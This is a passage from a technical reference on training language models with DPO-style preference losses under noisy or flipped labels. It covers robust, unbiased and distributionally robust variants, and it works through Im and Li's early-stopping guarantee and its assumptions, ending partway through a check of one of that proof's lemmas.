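Whether the corrected loss has a minimum depends on the original loss. For IPO, the same correction gives z² − z/(1 − 2ε) + 1/4, which has its minimum at a margin of 0.5/(1 − 2ε), so the target margin rises from 0.5 to 0.83 at ε = 0.2. The corrected hinge loss of SLiC has no lower bound (calculated for this reference).

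### The bounds and their premises

For a log-linear policy with training pairs that vary in every direction, robust DPO's estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C/(sβ(1 − 2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/N),

where C is a constant and s is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to √(d/N)/(1 − 2ε). Multiplying the bound by r_max·√(κ/2) gives a limit on the shortfall in reward, where r_max is the largest possible reward and κ measures coverage. Keeping the same guarantee under random flips takes the now familiar 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

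The theorem assumes ε is known. This can be true when someone flips labels on purpose, as in the privacy procedures that *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies. Otherwise, estimates differ widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values from 0.05 to 0.2 as sufficient for most annotation noise, whereas Gao and colleagues give a range of 0.2 to 0.4, based partly on disagreement rates. The correction's slope, ε/(1 − 2ε), is 0.056 at ε = 0.05 and 2 at ε = 0.4, a 36-fold difference. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing several values on held-out pairs.

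The theorem also requires a log-linear policy, in which the features are fixed and only the last layer is trained. If every layer is trained, the bound gains a term that does not shrink as N grows. This term depends on how strongly the network's output curves as its parameters change, and it increases with the flip rate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model with every layer trained approaches the ideal policy, however many labels it receives.

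Coverage matters because the starting model writes the responses that annotators compare. If it never cites sources, the comparisons contain no information about whether citations are good, so a policy that starts citing sources may do better or worse than its learned reward suggests. The guarantee does not hold if the starting model's responses never vary in some direction. If the responses do vary in that direction but the sampled training pairs don't, the shortfall bound gains a term proportional to N^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

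Even with good coverage, the theorem can require a very large number of labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable for κ to grow in proportion to d, which makes the required number of labels proportional to d². With 4,096 features, β = 0.1, policy scores between −1 and 1, and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the maximum reward, the formula gives about 3 trillion clean labels, or 8 trillion labels at ε = 0.2. This calculation, made for this report, sets κ = d and the unknown constant to 1. No preference dataset is close to that size, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement changes with ε than for choosing N.

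The bounded-reward assumption is needed to convert policy error into lost reward. The proof bounds the probability the trained policy puts on wrong responses, then assumes that each unit of that probability could lower the reward by as much as r_max. A few responses with extreme rewards can therefore loosen the bound for the whole dataset.

### Why large gaps can worsen the bound

The slope constant is

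s = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)),

where M is the largest margin the policy class allows. For large M this is close to e^(−M), so each extra unit of range multiplies the required N by about e² ≈ 7.4. M must be at least as large as the widest true reward gap, because otherwise the ideal policy would lie outside the class.

But wide gaps make ranking easier. The table shows both effects for a single pair at ε = 0.2. The third column gives the number of votes needed for a majority to be right with 95% probability, and the last gives the number needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5. Both columns were calculated for this reference, the last using a large-sample approximation.

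| True reward gap | Slope of the logistic curve | Labels to find the order | Labels to estimate the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 35 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 9 | 960 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 7 | 41,000 |

About 79.6% of recorded labels favour the better response at a gap of 5, and 79.9% at a gap of 6, a difference that hardly matters for learning which response ranks higher. A bound on estimation error can therefore make a dataset of clear-cut pairs look worse than one of close calls, even when the clear-cut pairs would lead to a lower preference risk.

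### Tests of robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, generated four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with 1 as the top score. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with labels flipped at random at ε = 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the mean rewards were as follows.

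| Training method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, noisy labels | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, noisy labels | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, noisy labels | 0.99 |

Robust DPO removed nearly all the measurable damage, but under favorable conditions. The flips were random, the method used the true ε, and the filter had removed the most closely matched pairs. Plain DPO's result also depended on when training stopped, with a mean reward of 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400.

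In the same task, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model reached a mean reward of 0.78 when the reward model was trained with the standard loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. Label smoothing, which the conservative loss uses, therefore improved results with a separate reward model, although it had hurt DPO.

The dialogue experiment used HH-RLHF without added flips. Robust DPO worked best at ε = 0.1 among values from 0.1 to 0.4, and conservative DPO was run at the same value without a separate search. The table shows the reported percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model. A language model judged wins against the dataset's preferred responses.

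| Starting model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The gains over plain DPO are smaller here, and noise correction may not explain all of them. At ε = 0.1, robust DPO adds 0.125 to the weight of every update, so it also trains more aggressively.

More recent tests support the order of the three methods. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. On a scale where 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, conservative DPO scored 0.76–0.91 across the six combinations of task and flip rate, and robust DPO scored 1.22–1.41. IPO also lost to plain DPO in all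 six.

### What a wrong guess does

Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the developer enters a guess e. If a share q of recorded labels favours response a, robust DPO fits the probability

(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

When e = ε, this recovers the true preference probability. The table shows the fitted margins for a true flip rate of 0.2, calculated for this reference assuming unlimited labels and a model that can fit each pair separately.

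| True reward gap | e = 0 (plain DPO) | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 (correct) | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 3.00 | No limit |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, the loss corrects only part of the shrinkage in the reward gaps. If it is too high, the loss exaggerates the gaps. For example, with a true rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.3, every fitted gap whose true value is above about 1.6 grows without limit. The order within each pair stays correct for any assumed rate below 0.5. However, the fitted log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons only when the assumed rate is right, so a reward model trained with the wrong rate can still misorder responses that annotators never compared directly.

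A single flip rate causes both errors at once when noise varies across pairs. If half the pairs have no flips and the other half have 40%, the average is 20%. Setting e = 0.2 in the loss lets margins grow without limit for clean pairs with a gap above 1.39, but caps them at 0.69 in the noisy half (calculated for this reference). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a rate for each pair.

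In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid guessing the flip rate by using losses for which f(z) + f(−z) is constant, such as the sigmoid loss, f(z) = σ(−z). As with the unhinged loss, random flips leave the best model unchanged, whatever the flip rate. They also prove that a reward with the correct ranking leads to a policy that earns more true reward than the reference model. The improvement may be tiny, since the proof doesn't require the gaps between rewards to be accurate. The sigmoid loss favours an unlimited margin for even the slightest true preference.

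The argument extends to annotators who favour a response because of its position, such as the one shown first. Randomly swapping positions turns this bias into a single average flip rate. But that rate applies equally to every pair only if position is unrelated to content. If the first response always comes from the stronger model, the errors still depend on which model wrote the better response.

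### Unbiased DPO

*Unbiased DPO* comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. It includes the flips in the predicted probability of each recorded label:

loss = −log[(1 − e)σ(z) + eσ(−z)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss, up to a constant, in 2024 and rejected it as biased because its average over the flips isn't the plain DPO loss. Despite this bias, with unlimited data and the correct flip rate, the loss is lowest at the true reward gaps, just like robust DPO's.

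The two losses behave very differently with limited data. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a margin toward the recorded label at ε = 0.2, before multiplying by β. A negative value means that the loss narrows the margin. The values were calculated for this reference.

| Method | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
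| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

A margin of −3 means that the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. Robust DPO makes its largest updates on such pairs and relies on other, correct labels to offset the error if this label is flipped. Unbiased DPO makes only a small update. Its loss is bounded on both sides, so memorizing labels can't lower it without limit, but a correct label has little effect when the model is confidently wrong.

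Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm their method, Unbiased DPO, but they assume that every true preference is certain. Under that assumption the ideal margin is infinite, so no margin can be too large. If some preferences are uncertain, the values in the table of wrong guesses also apply to Unbiased DPO, and overestimating the flip rate makes the margins too large. They write that robust DPO lacks this tolerance. However, under their assumption and with unlimited data, robust DPO also reaches an infinite margin in the right direction (calculated for this reference), so its disadvantage comes from how it behaves with limited data.

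The experiments tested the methods on dialogues from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model for Llama-3.2-3B with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped.

| Method | Dialogue: 0 / 20 / 40% | Summaries: 0 / 20 / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
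| IPO | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

Unbiased DPO's advantage over robust DPO is usually small, and it disappears for summaries when 40% of the labels are flipped. The advantage is larger when the same losses are used to train a separate reward model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate was 79.4% with the unbiased loss, 75.7% with the robust loss and 75.5% with the standard loss.

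Robust DPO also beat plain DPO on summaries by almost 14 points when no flips were added. Errors in the original labels could explain this gap, but so could a difference in how the two losses behave during training. IPO did much better than plain DPO here, while Qu and colleagues found the opposite, so settings such as the learning rate and β may matter as much as the choice of loss.

### Distributionally robust variants

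Another approach, distributionally robust optimization, does not require an exact flip rate. It trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. When applied to whole preference pairs, it gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, many of which may have flipped labels.

The best-known variant, Dr.DPO, does the reverse and gives high-loss pairs less weight. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, which introduced it in 2025, distinguishes low-quality text from wrong pair labels and argues that plain DPO already has some protection against the first. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Dr.DPO scored 1.24–1.52 against plain DPO, above robust DPO in five of the six settings. The exception was summaries at 40% flips, whereas Wang and colleagues found that Dr.DPO was the best method for Llama's summaries at that rate, with a win rate of 82.9%. *Scalable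 Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, despite the lower weights, the influence of a flipped pair need not vanish even as the pair becomes arbitrarily extreme.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the worst case only to the preference probability. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of how often people prefer response a, such as a share of votes. It then considers every probability p with

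(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the degree of caution, and trains on the one that most contradicts the model. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, this is the same as adding √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin to the plain loss. Like conservative DPO, the method therefore narrows margins, but it does so most when annotators are evenly split. With ρ = 0.1, pairs with q between 35% and 65% get a margin of zero (calculated for this reference, treating each pair separately). With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. It therefore offers no protection on most existing datasets unless someone first softens the labels.

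In tests on UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues treated a reward model's probabilities as the truth and mixed in flips. With 30% flips, plain DPO had a win rate of 28.2% against the dataset's preferred responses, Dr.DPO 29.1%, and the best version of DPO-PRO 27.8%. With the best choice of ρ, DPO-PRO beat plain DPO both when there were no flips (32.6% to 29.8%) and at 60% flips (24.1% to 21.8%). But at 60% most preferences are reversed, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

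A second task was to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide whom to call. With clean preferences, plain DPO achieved a win rate of 55.0%, Dr.DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% flips, the order reversed, and the win rates were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9% respectively. DPO-PRO used ρ = 0.1 here, and with the same setting it also trailed plain DPO on UltraFeedback without flips, at 27.2%. Both results without flips fit the method's design, because caution discards useful information when the preferences are reliable. It is harder to explain why both robust methods improved sharply when noise was added. Flips remove information, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training or judging.

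## A guarantee for ordinary training stopped early

Robust DPO and related methods change the loss to handle wrong labels. Im and Li proved that unmodified DPO, IPO and SLiC can also tolerate randomly flipped labels if training stops early and the embeddings form two concentrated, well-separated classes. The developer doesn't have to know the flip rate.

### Early learning and late memorization

The idea comes from work on classifiers. When some labels are wrong, a network usually learns the pattern that most examples share before it memorizes individual errors. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proved this for a network with one hidden layer and data in tight clusters. With two classes, its condition allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong (calculated for this reference), and the network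 still predicts the true label everywhere if training stops in time. To fit the wrong labels, the weights would have to move much further from their starting values.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) found the same two phases in a linear classifier. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, so the weights move towards an average dominated by the correctly labelled majority. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, they lose influence and the wrongly labelled ones gain it. If training continues, the classifier eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones. The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, which gives the classifier enough parameters to memorize the labels.

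The first version for preference data, Im and Li's *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), assumed correct labels and followed the learned margins through a limited number of training steps. The simplified form of its risk bound falls below 1 only with more than about 5.6 billion examples per cluster (calculated for this reference). Im and Li's version for noisy labels, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, uses a different description of the data and gives a different kind of bound.

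### Two answers and two clusters

Suppose a developer wants to give a model a cautious personality. Each prompt consists of the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement. The preferred response is "Yes" for statements about playing it safe and "No" for statements such as "I enjoy taking large risks with investments or decisions". Every preference pair therefore contains the same two responses, each a single token. A prompt is positive if its preferred response is "Yes" and negative if it is "No". The training set has N/2 prompts of each kind.

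The model turns each prompt into an embedding h, a vector of d numbers, and its last layer turns h into a score for every token. In the proof, only this last layer changes during training. Let u be the change, since the start of training, in the weights for "Yes" minus the weights for "No". The learned margin is then

z = βu·h for a positive prompt, and z = −βu·h for a negative one.

The embeddings with u·h = 0 form the decision boundary, a flat surface through the origin. The preference risk is the probability that a new prompt falls on the wrong side of this surface or exactly on it.

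This formula doesn't apply to longer responses because the model computes a new embedding after every token, so the preferred and rejected responses no longer share an embedding. Im and Li (2024) derive equations for this case, with extra terms for the model's predictions at each position, but they give no guarantee for it.

All embeddings in the theorem have length one, so they lie on a sphere. Within each class they follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Its density is proportional to

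exp(κμ·h),

where μ is the mean direction of the class. At κ = 0 the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, and as κ grows they cluster more tightly around μ.

In high dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to μ. Keeping embeddings at a given typical angle from μ therefore requires a larger κ when d is larger. Im and Li adjust for this by defining the concentration as γ = 2κ/d. When d is large, the cosine of the angle between an embedding and its mean direction is usually close to

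a₀ = (√(1 + γ²) − 1)/γ.

| Concentration γ | Typical cosine a₀ | Typical angle from the mean direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.06 | 86° |
| 1/2 | 0.24 | 76° |
| 2 | 0.62 | 52° |
| 10 | 0.90 | 25° |

Even at γ = 2, a typical embedding is 52° from the mean direction of its class (calculated for this reference). The class can still be easy to recognize, because its members deviate from the mean in many different directions and share only the component along the mean.

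The positive class has mean direction μ₊ and the negative class has mean direction μ₋. Both classes have the same concentration, and the angle between their means is 2φ. The best boundary lies midway, at an angle of φ from each mean. Each training label then flips with probability ε.

### The theorem in full

The theorem contains an allowance δ for how far the boundary may turn during training. Here δ is a small angle in radians, not a failure probability. The full version assumes that

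- N is at least 25 and d is at least 64
- tan φ is at most √(log N)
- γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ is greater than zero
- the learning rate times the number of steps is at most sin(δ)/(4β²D).

D is the largest absolute value of the loss function's second derivative at non-negative margins. The last condition treats training as a continuous process, which is a good approximation when the steps are small.

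Now let

K = 16/(γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ)² + 3/2.

If the flip rate satisfies

0 ≤ ε ≤ 1/2 − K · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N),

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²) over training sets,

preference risk ≤ c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where c is a positive constant that Im and Li do not specify.

The condition with cos φ requires a wide angle between the classes, but the condition with tan φ limits that angle to a maximum that rises slowly with N.

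The loss matters only through D, which is 1/4 for DPO and 2 for IPO. SLiC's hinge loss has no second derivative at its corner, so Im and Li set D = 1/(2β) instead. The last column of the table gives the permitted number of steps for β = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 (calculated for this reference).

| Loss | D | Limit on learning rate × steps | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
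| DPO | 1/4 | sin(δ)/β² | 100 |
| IPO | 2 | sin(δ)/(8β²) | 12 |
| SLiC | 1/(2β) | sin(δ)/(2β) | 5 |

### How many labels and how low a risk

Rearranging the condition on the flip rate gives a sample complexity:

N/log N ≥ 4K²(2 + γ)² / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²).

If K is fixed and γ is small, N must therefore grow like 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence on ε is the same as for the averaging learner and robust DPO, so raising the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.4 again multiplies the required N/log N by nine. N itself grows somewhat more because of the logarithm. For example, if N/log N had to be 100 at ε = 0.2, N would rise from about 650 to 8,100, a factor of 12.5 (calculated for this reference).

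Reducing γ from 1/4 to 1/8 multiplies the right-hand side by about 3.6 if K stays the same. But K also rises when γ falls or the angle between the classes narrows, so Im and Li say that N must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²) when the classes are less concentrated or less separated.

The strength of the bound on the preference risk depends on the embeddings. The number of labels N and the flip rate ε do not appear in the bound, but they determine whether the guarantee applies. Once N is large enough, additional labels extend the guarantee to higher flip rates and make it more likely to hold, but they do not lower the bound. The error bounds for robust DPO, by contrast, shrink steadily as N grows.

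The table, calculated for this reference, gives the exponential without the unknown constant c. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Im and Li's experiments, has 4,096 dimensions.

| Concentration γ | d = 512 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.47 | 0.0024 |
| 1/4 | 0.058 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1/2 | 0.00004 | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶ |

At d = 512, a concentration of 1/2 gives a very low value, while 1/8 gives 0.47, hardly better than a coin toss at 0.5. For small γ, the exponent is close to dγ²/10, so halving γ reduces the exponent to about a quarter of its size.

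More dimensions strengthen the bound only if γ stays the same. If d doubles from 512 to 1,024 while κ remains 128, γ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the exponential rises from 0.00004 to 0.0034 (calculated for this reference).

### The first step averages the labelled embeddings

The proof begins with the first training step, when all margins are zero and every pair has the same weight: 1/2 for DPO, and 1 for IPO and SLiC. Let s be +1 if the recorded label favours "Yes" and −1 if it favours "No". The first step then moves u in the direction of

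m = (1/N) · Σ sᵢhᵢ,

the average of the embeddings with their recorded signs. The three losses therefore start in the same direction and differ only in speed. After this step, the model ranks new pairs exactly as the averaging learner described earlier would.

Im and Li (2024) write the effect of one pair on another as a product of two factors, whether the pairs share a preference and how similar their embeddings are. If someone mistakenly labels a cautious statement "No", the first training step pushes similar cautious statements towards "No" as strongly as a correct label would have pushed them towards "Yes". The step doesn't affect statements whose embeddings are perpendicular to that of the mislabeled statement.

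Let A be the average cosine between an embedding and its mean direction. With random flips, the expected value of m is

(1 − 2ε) · A · (μ₊ − μ₋)/2.

As in the averaging model, flips shorten this vector without turning it, so it stays perpendicular to the best boundary.

### Concentration limits the tilt

A real training set deviates from this expectation by chance. The next lemma splits the signed average for each class into a part along the class's mean direction and a part perpendicular to it.

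Im and Li apply Hoeffding's inequality to the part along the mean. The signed cosines lie between −1 and 1, so their average over N/2 prompts is within 2√(log N/N) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − 2/N. The sideways parts point in random directions and tend to cancel. By the lemma, their average has length at most 4/N with probability at least 1 − 4/(N²d²). This bound shrinks much faster than the usual 1/√N. Adding the failure probabilities for both classes gives the 4/N + 8/(N²d²) in the theorem.

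Chance differences between the classes can also tilt the boundary. If more flips happen to hit the negative prompts, their average becomes shorter, and m leans towards the mean direction of the positive class. Taking this into account, the lemma puts the cosine of the angle between m and μ₊ − μ₋ at no less than

1 − 5/√N − 5√(log N/N) / ((1 − 2ε)γ/(2 + γ) + 2√(log N/N)).

For γ = 2 and ε = 0.2, this formula limits the tilt to 58° with 10,000 labels and 21° with a million. At ε = 0.4, the limit with a million labels is 35° (calculated for this reference).

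### Early stopping limits the turn

After the first step, the margins are no longer all equal, so DPO and IPO begin to weight the pairs unequally. The boundary can then turn away from its initial position. Im and Li bound how far it turns by looking at how quickly each margin grows.

Let V be the fastest rate at which any margin could grow at the start. Take a new prompt whose embedding has a cosine of at least δ with the direction of m. Its u·h starts to increase at a rate of at least δV. In the early period that the lemma considers, no margin changes faster than 2V. The second derivative of the loss is at most D, so the growth rate itself can change by at most 4β²DV per unit of training time, where training time is the learning rate times the number of steps. Cancelling a growth rate of δV therefore takes a training time of at least

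δ/(4β²D).

Until then, u·h keeps increasing and the prompt stays on the side where the first step put it. The same argument applies to prompts on the other side. Only embeddings within an angle of arcsin δ of the initial boundary can change sides, so the boundary turns by at most that angle. The theorem replaces δ with sin δ in the time limit, which makes the bound on the turn exactly δ.

Under DPO, no learned margin can exceed about δ in the permitted time (calculated for this reference). All pairs, including those with flipped labels, therefore still have nearly equal weight, and memorization has hardly begun. SLiC's hinge loss instead has a constant slope at every margin below 1, so the boundary does not turn until some margin reaches 1. The choice of D ensures that training ends before then.

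### Counting the embeddings near the boundary

The last step finds how many new prompts could lie on the wrong side of a slightly tilted boundary. The best boundary is at an angle of φ from μ₊, so any embedding closer than φ to μ₊ is on the correct side. In terms of cosines, it is safe if its cosine with μ₊ exceeds cos φ. A tilted boundary requires a larger cosine, and Im and Li treat an embedding as safe if its cosine with its own mean is at least

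cos φ + (allowance for the tilt) + 2√δ,

where the last term covers the turn during training. Embeddings below this value may still be on the correct side, but the proof counts them all as errors.

The share of embeddings below a given cosine follows from the von Mises–Fisher distribution. The density of the cosine a is proportional to

e^(κa) · (1 − a²)^((d − 3)/2).

The exponential favours embeddings close to the mean direction. The other factor reflects the fact that a high-dimensional sphere has far more points nearly perpendicular to any given direction than close to it. The product peaks near a₀ and falls off steeply on both sides. For any z between 0 and a₀, the probability that the cosine is at most z is no more than about

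exp[(d/2) · (γ(z − a₀) + log((1 − z²)/(1 − a₀²)))].

Im and Li choose the cutoff z = γ/(5(γ + 2)), which turns this expression into the exponential in the theorem. At γ = 1/2 and d = 512, the cutoff is 0.04. The typical cosine is 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the cutoff is nearly five standard deviations below it (calculated for this reference). The constant c accounts for approximation errors that shrink in proportion to 1/d.

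The guarantee therefore holds if the safe cosine is no larger than this cutoff:

cos φ + (allowance for the tilt) + 2√δ ≤ γ/(5(γ + 2)).

The allowance for the tilt is at most

4√2 · (log N/N)^(1/4) / √((1 − 2ε)γ/(2 + γ)).

Substituting this and solving for ε gives the condition on the flip rate, including the 16 in K. The 3/2 in K comes from a smaller limit on ε that the lemma about the tilt requires.

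### Why risk rises almost linearly near one half

Im and Li also prove a result about flip rates near 1/2, where the guarantee no longer applies. Let R(ε) be the preference risk averaged over random training sets and random flips. Then

R(ε) = 1 − R(1 − ε).

To see why, suppose that only the third and eighth of ten training labels are flipped. At flip rate ε, this pattern has probability ε²(1 − ε)⁸. The opposite pattern, which flips only the other eight labels, has the same probability at flip rate 1 − ε. Every pattern at flip rate ε has an opposite that is equally likely at flip rate 1 − ε.

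If training ends at u, training with every recorded label reversed ends at −u. Each pair pushes u in the opposite direction, but its margin relative to its recorded label follows the same path as before, so the loss gives the pair the same weight throughout training. The two models rank every new pair in opposite orders, so one is right whenever the other is wrong. If the average risk is 5% with 30% of labels flipped, it must therefore be 95% with 70% flipped.

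Setting ε = 1/2 in the formula gives R(1/2) = 1/2. Differentiating it twice gives

R″(ε) = −R″(1 − ε),

and at ε = 1/2 this is possible only if the second derivative is zero. The curve therefore has no curvature at that point. Close to it,

R(ε) ≈ 1/2 − b(1/2 − ε),

where b is the slope at ε = 1/2. The error of this straight line is of order (1/2 − ε)³, because the fourth and all other even derivatives vanish as well. In the averaging model with S = 2, d = 100 and N = 1,000, for example, the risk is 31% at ε = 0.48, 40% at 0.49 and 50% at 0.50 (calculated for this reference).

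This argument assumes that flips are random and that u starts at zero, but it doesn't use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the angle between the classes or the limit on training time. It doesn't determine the slope b or how far the nearly straight part extends. With many labels and well-separated embeddings, the risk can stay near zero over most of the range of flip rates and then climb steeply to 1/2. With few labels or poor separation, it starts to climb much earlier, and the final rise is gentler.

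### Uncertain labels

The theorem also covers ω-uncertain labels, where mistakes are more common on close calls and at larger ω. For this case Im and Li define the true reward gap between "Yes" and "No" as

κ(μ₊ − μ₋)·h.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of a "Yes" label then equals the probability that a prompt with embedding h belongs to the positive class. Annotators are almost certain about prompts far from the best boundary and undecided about prompts on it. In this setup, a wide reward gap always means the embedding is far from the boundary.

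The proof converts ω into an equivalent flip rate. Take a positive prompt whose cosine with μ₊ is a. Its reward gap is smallest if its sideways part leans directly towards μ₋, and Im and Li assume this worst case for every prompt. In high dimensions nearly all cosines are close to a₀, so they also replace a with a₀. The expected share of wrong labels is then at most

ε_ω = σ(−(κ/ω) · (a₀(1 − cos 2φ) − sin 2φ · √(1 − a₀²))),

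plus a term of order 1/d. The value of a₀ here includes a small correction for finite d. The conversion also requires a₀ > cos φ, meaning that a typical embedding is closer to its own mean than the best boundary is. Otherwise ε_ω would be 1/2 or more.

Suppose d = 512, γ = 1/2 and the mean directions are 170° apart. The formula gives an ε_ω of practically zero at ω = 1, rising to 0.2 at ω ≈ 28 and 0.4 at ω ≈ 95. Because of the worst-case assumption, ε_ω overstates the noise. At ω = 28, only about 11% of labels would be wrong (calculated for this reference).

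The guarantee for uncertain labels has the same form as before, with ε_ω in place of ε and a slightly stricter limit:

ε_ω ≤ 1/2 − K · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N) − C/d,

where C is another unspecified constant. Im and Li consider the last term insignificant for models with thousands of dimensions. The bound on the preference risk and the probability that it holds are the same as for random flips.

Im and Li can reuse most of the earlier proof because uncertain labels are wrong mainly near the boundary. Embeddings far from the boundary are more often labeled correctly, and they move the average most strongly in the right direction. The limit on how far the boundary turns doesn't depend on the data distribution, so it applies here unchanged.

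The symmetry argument also applies here, with −ω in place of 1 − ε. A negative ω reverses every preference probability, so the average risks of the models trained at ω and −ω add up to 1. As ω grows without limit, the labels become coin tosses, ε_ω approaches 1/2, and the average risk again approaches 1/2 along a nearly straight line.

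## Whether the conditions of the early-stopping guarantee hold

No existing preference dataset could meet the conditions of Im and Li's theorem. Their experiments still show much of the predicted behaviour, on artificial data and on language models that violate several of the conditions.

### The required angle and number of labels

The theorem requires γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ to be greater than zero, where 2φ is the angle between the mean directions of the two classes. Since γ/(γ + 2) is always below 1, cos φ must be below 0.2. φ must therefore be larger than 78.4°, so the mean directions must be more than 156° apart, which is almost opposite.

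Another condition, tan φ ≤ √(log N), works against this one. When cos φ = 0.2, tan φ = √24, so N must be at least e^24, or about 26 billion labels. Lower concentration makes the requirement much stricter. The last column of the table, calculated for this reference, leaves out the tan φ condition. It gives the smallest number of labels for which the theorem's formula permits a flip rate of zero when the classes have exactly opposite means.

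| Concentration γ | Smallest angle between means | Labels, from the tan φ condition | Labels, from the noise formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 175° | 10^271 | 260 billion |
| 2 | 169° | 10^43 | 840 million |
| 10 | 161° | 1.6 × 10^15 | 33 million |
| Unlimited | 157° | 26 billion | 10 million |

The 10 million in the last row assumes the best possible case, with cos φ = 0, unlimited concentration and a negligible δ. K is then 16/0.2² + 3/2 = 401.5. The permitted flip rate is 1/2 − K√(log N/N), which is positive only when N/log N exceeds 4K², or about 645,000. Tolerating ε = 0.2 requires about 31 million labels, and ε = 0.4 about 315 million. Meeting every condition at once requires about a trillion labels even at ε = 0, because K is very large when the angle is near its minimum (calculated for this reference).

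HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which gathered publicly available preference data and filtered it automatically, worked with tens of millions. A collection of that size could supply the number of pairs the noise formula requires in the best case, but not 26 billion pairs.

The tan φ condition is probably a by-product of the proof. It excludes class means that point in exactly opposite directions, where tan φ is infinite, although these should be the easiest case. Suppose each class's average embedding points exactly along its mean direction, but one average is shorter by a fraction t. The boundary then tilts by about (t/2)/tan φ, so the tilt shrinks as the angle between the means widens and disappears when they are opposite (calculated for this reference).

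The 156° requirement also overstates the difficulty. The proof treats the part of each embedding perpendicular to its class mean as if it pointed directly towards the other class. In hundreds of dimensions, a random perpendicular part has almost no component in any particular direction. With γ = 1/2, d = 512 and means 120° apart, the best boundary misranks fewer than one prompt in a million (calculated for this reference), but the theorem would require an angle of at least 175°.

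### An error in the concentration lemma

According to one lemma in the proof, the average of these sideways parts within a class has length at most 4/N with high probability. A variance calculation made for this reference shows that the length is usually much greater.

Let n = N/2 be the number of prompts in the class, pᵢ the sideways part of embedding i, and aᵢ its cosine with the mean direction. Embeddings have length one, so |pᵢ|² = 1 − aᵢ². The squared length of the average is

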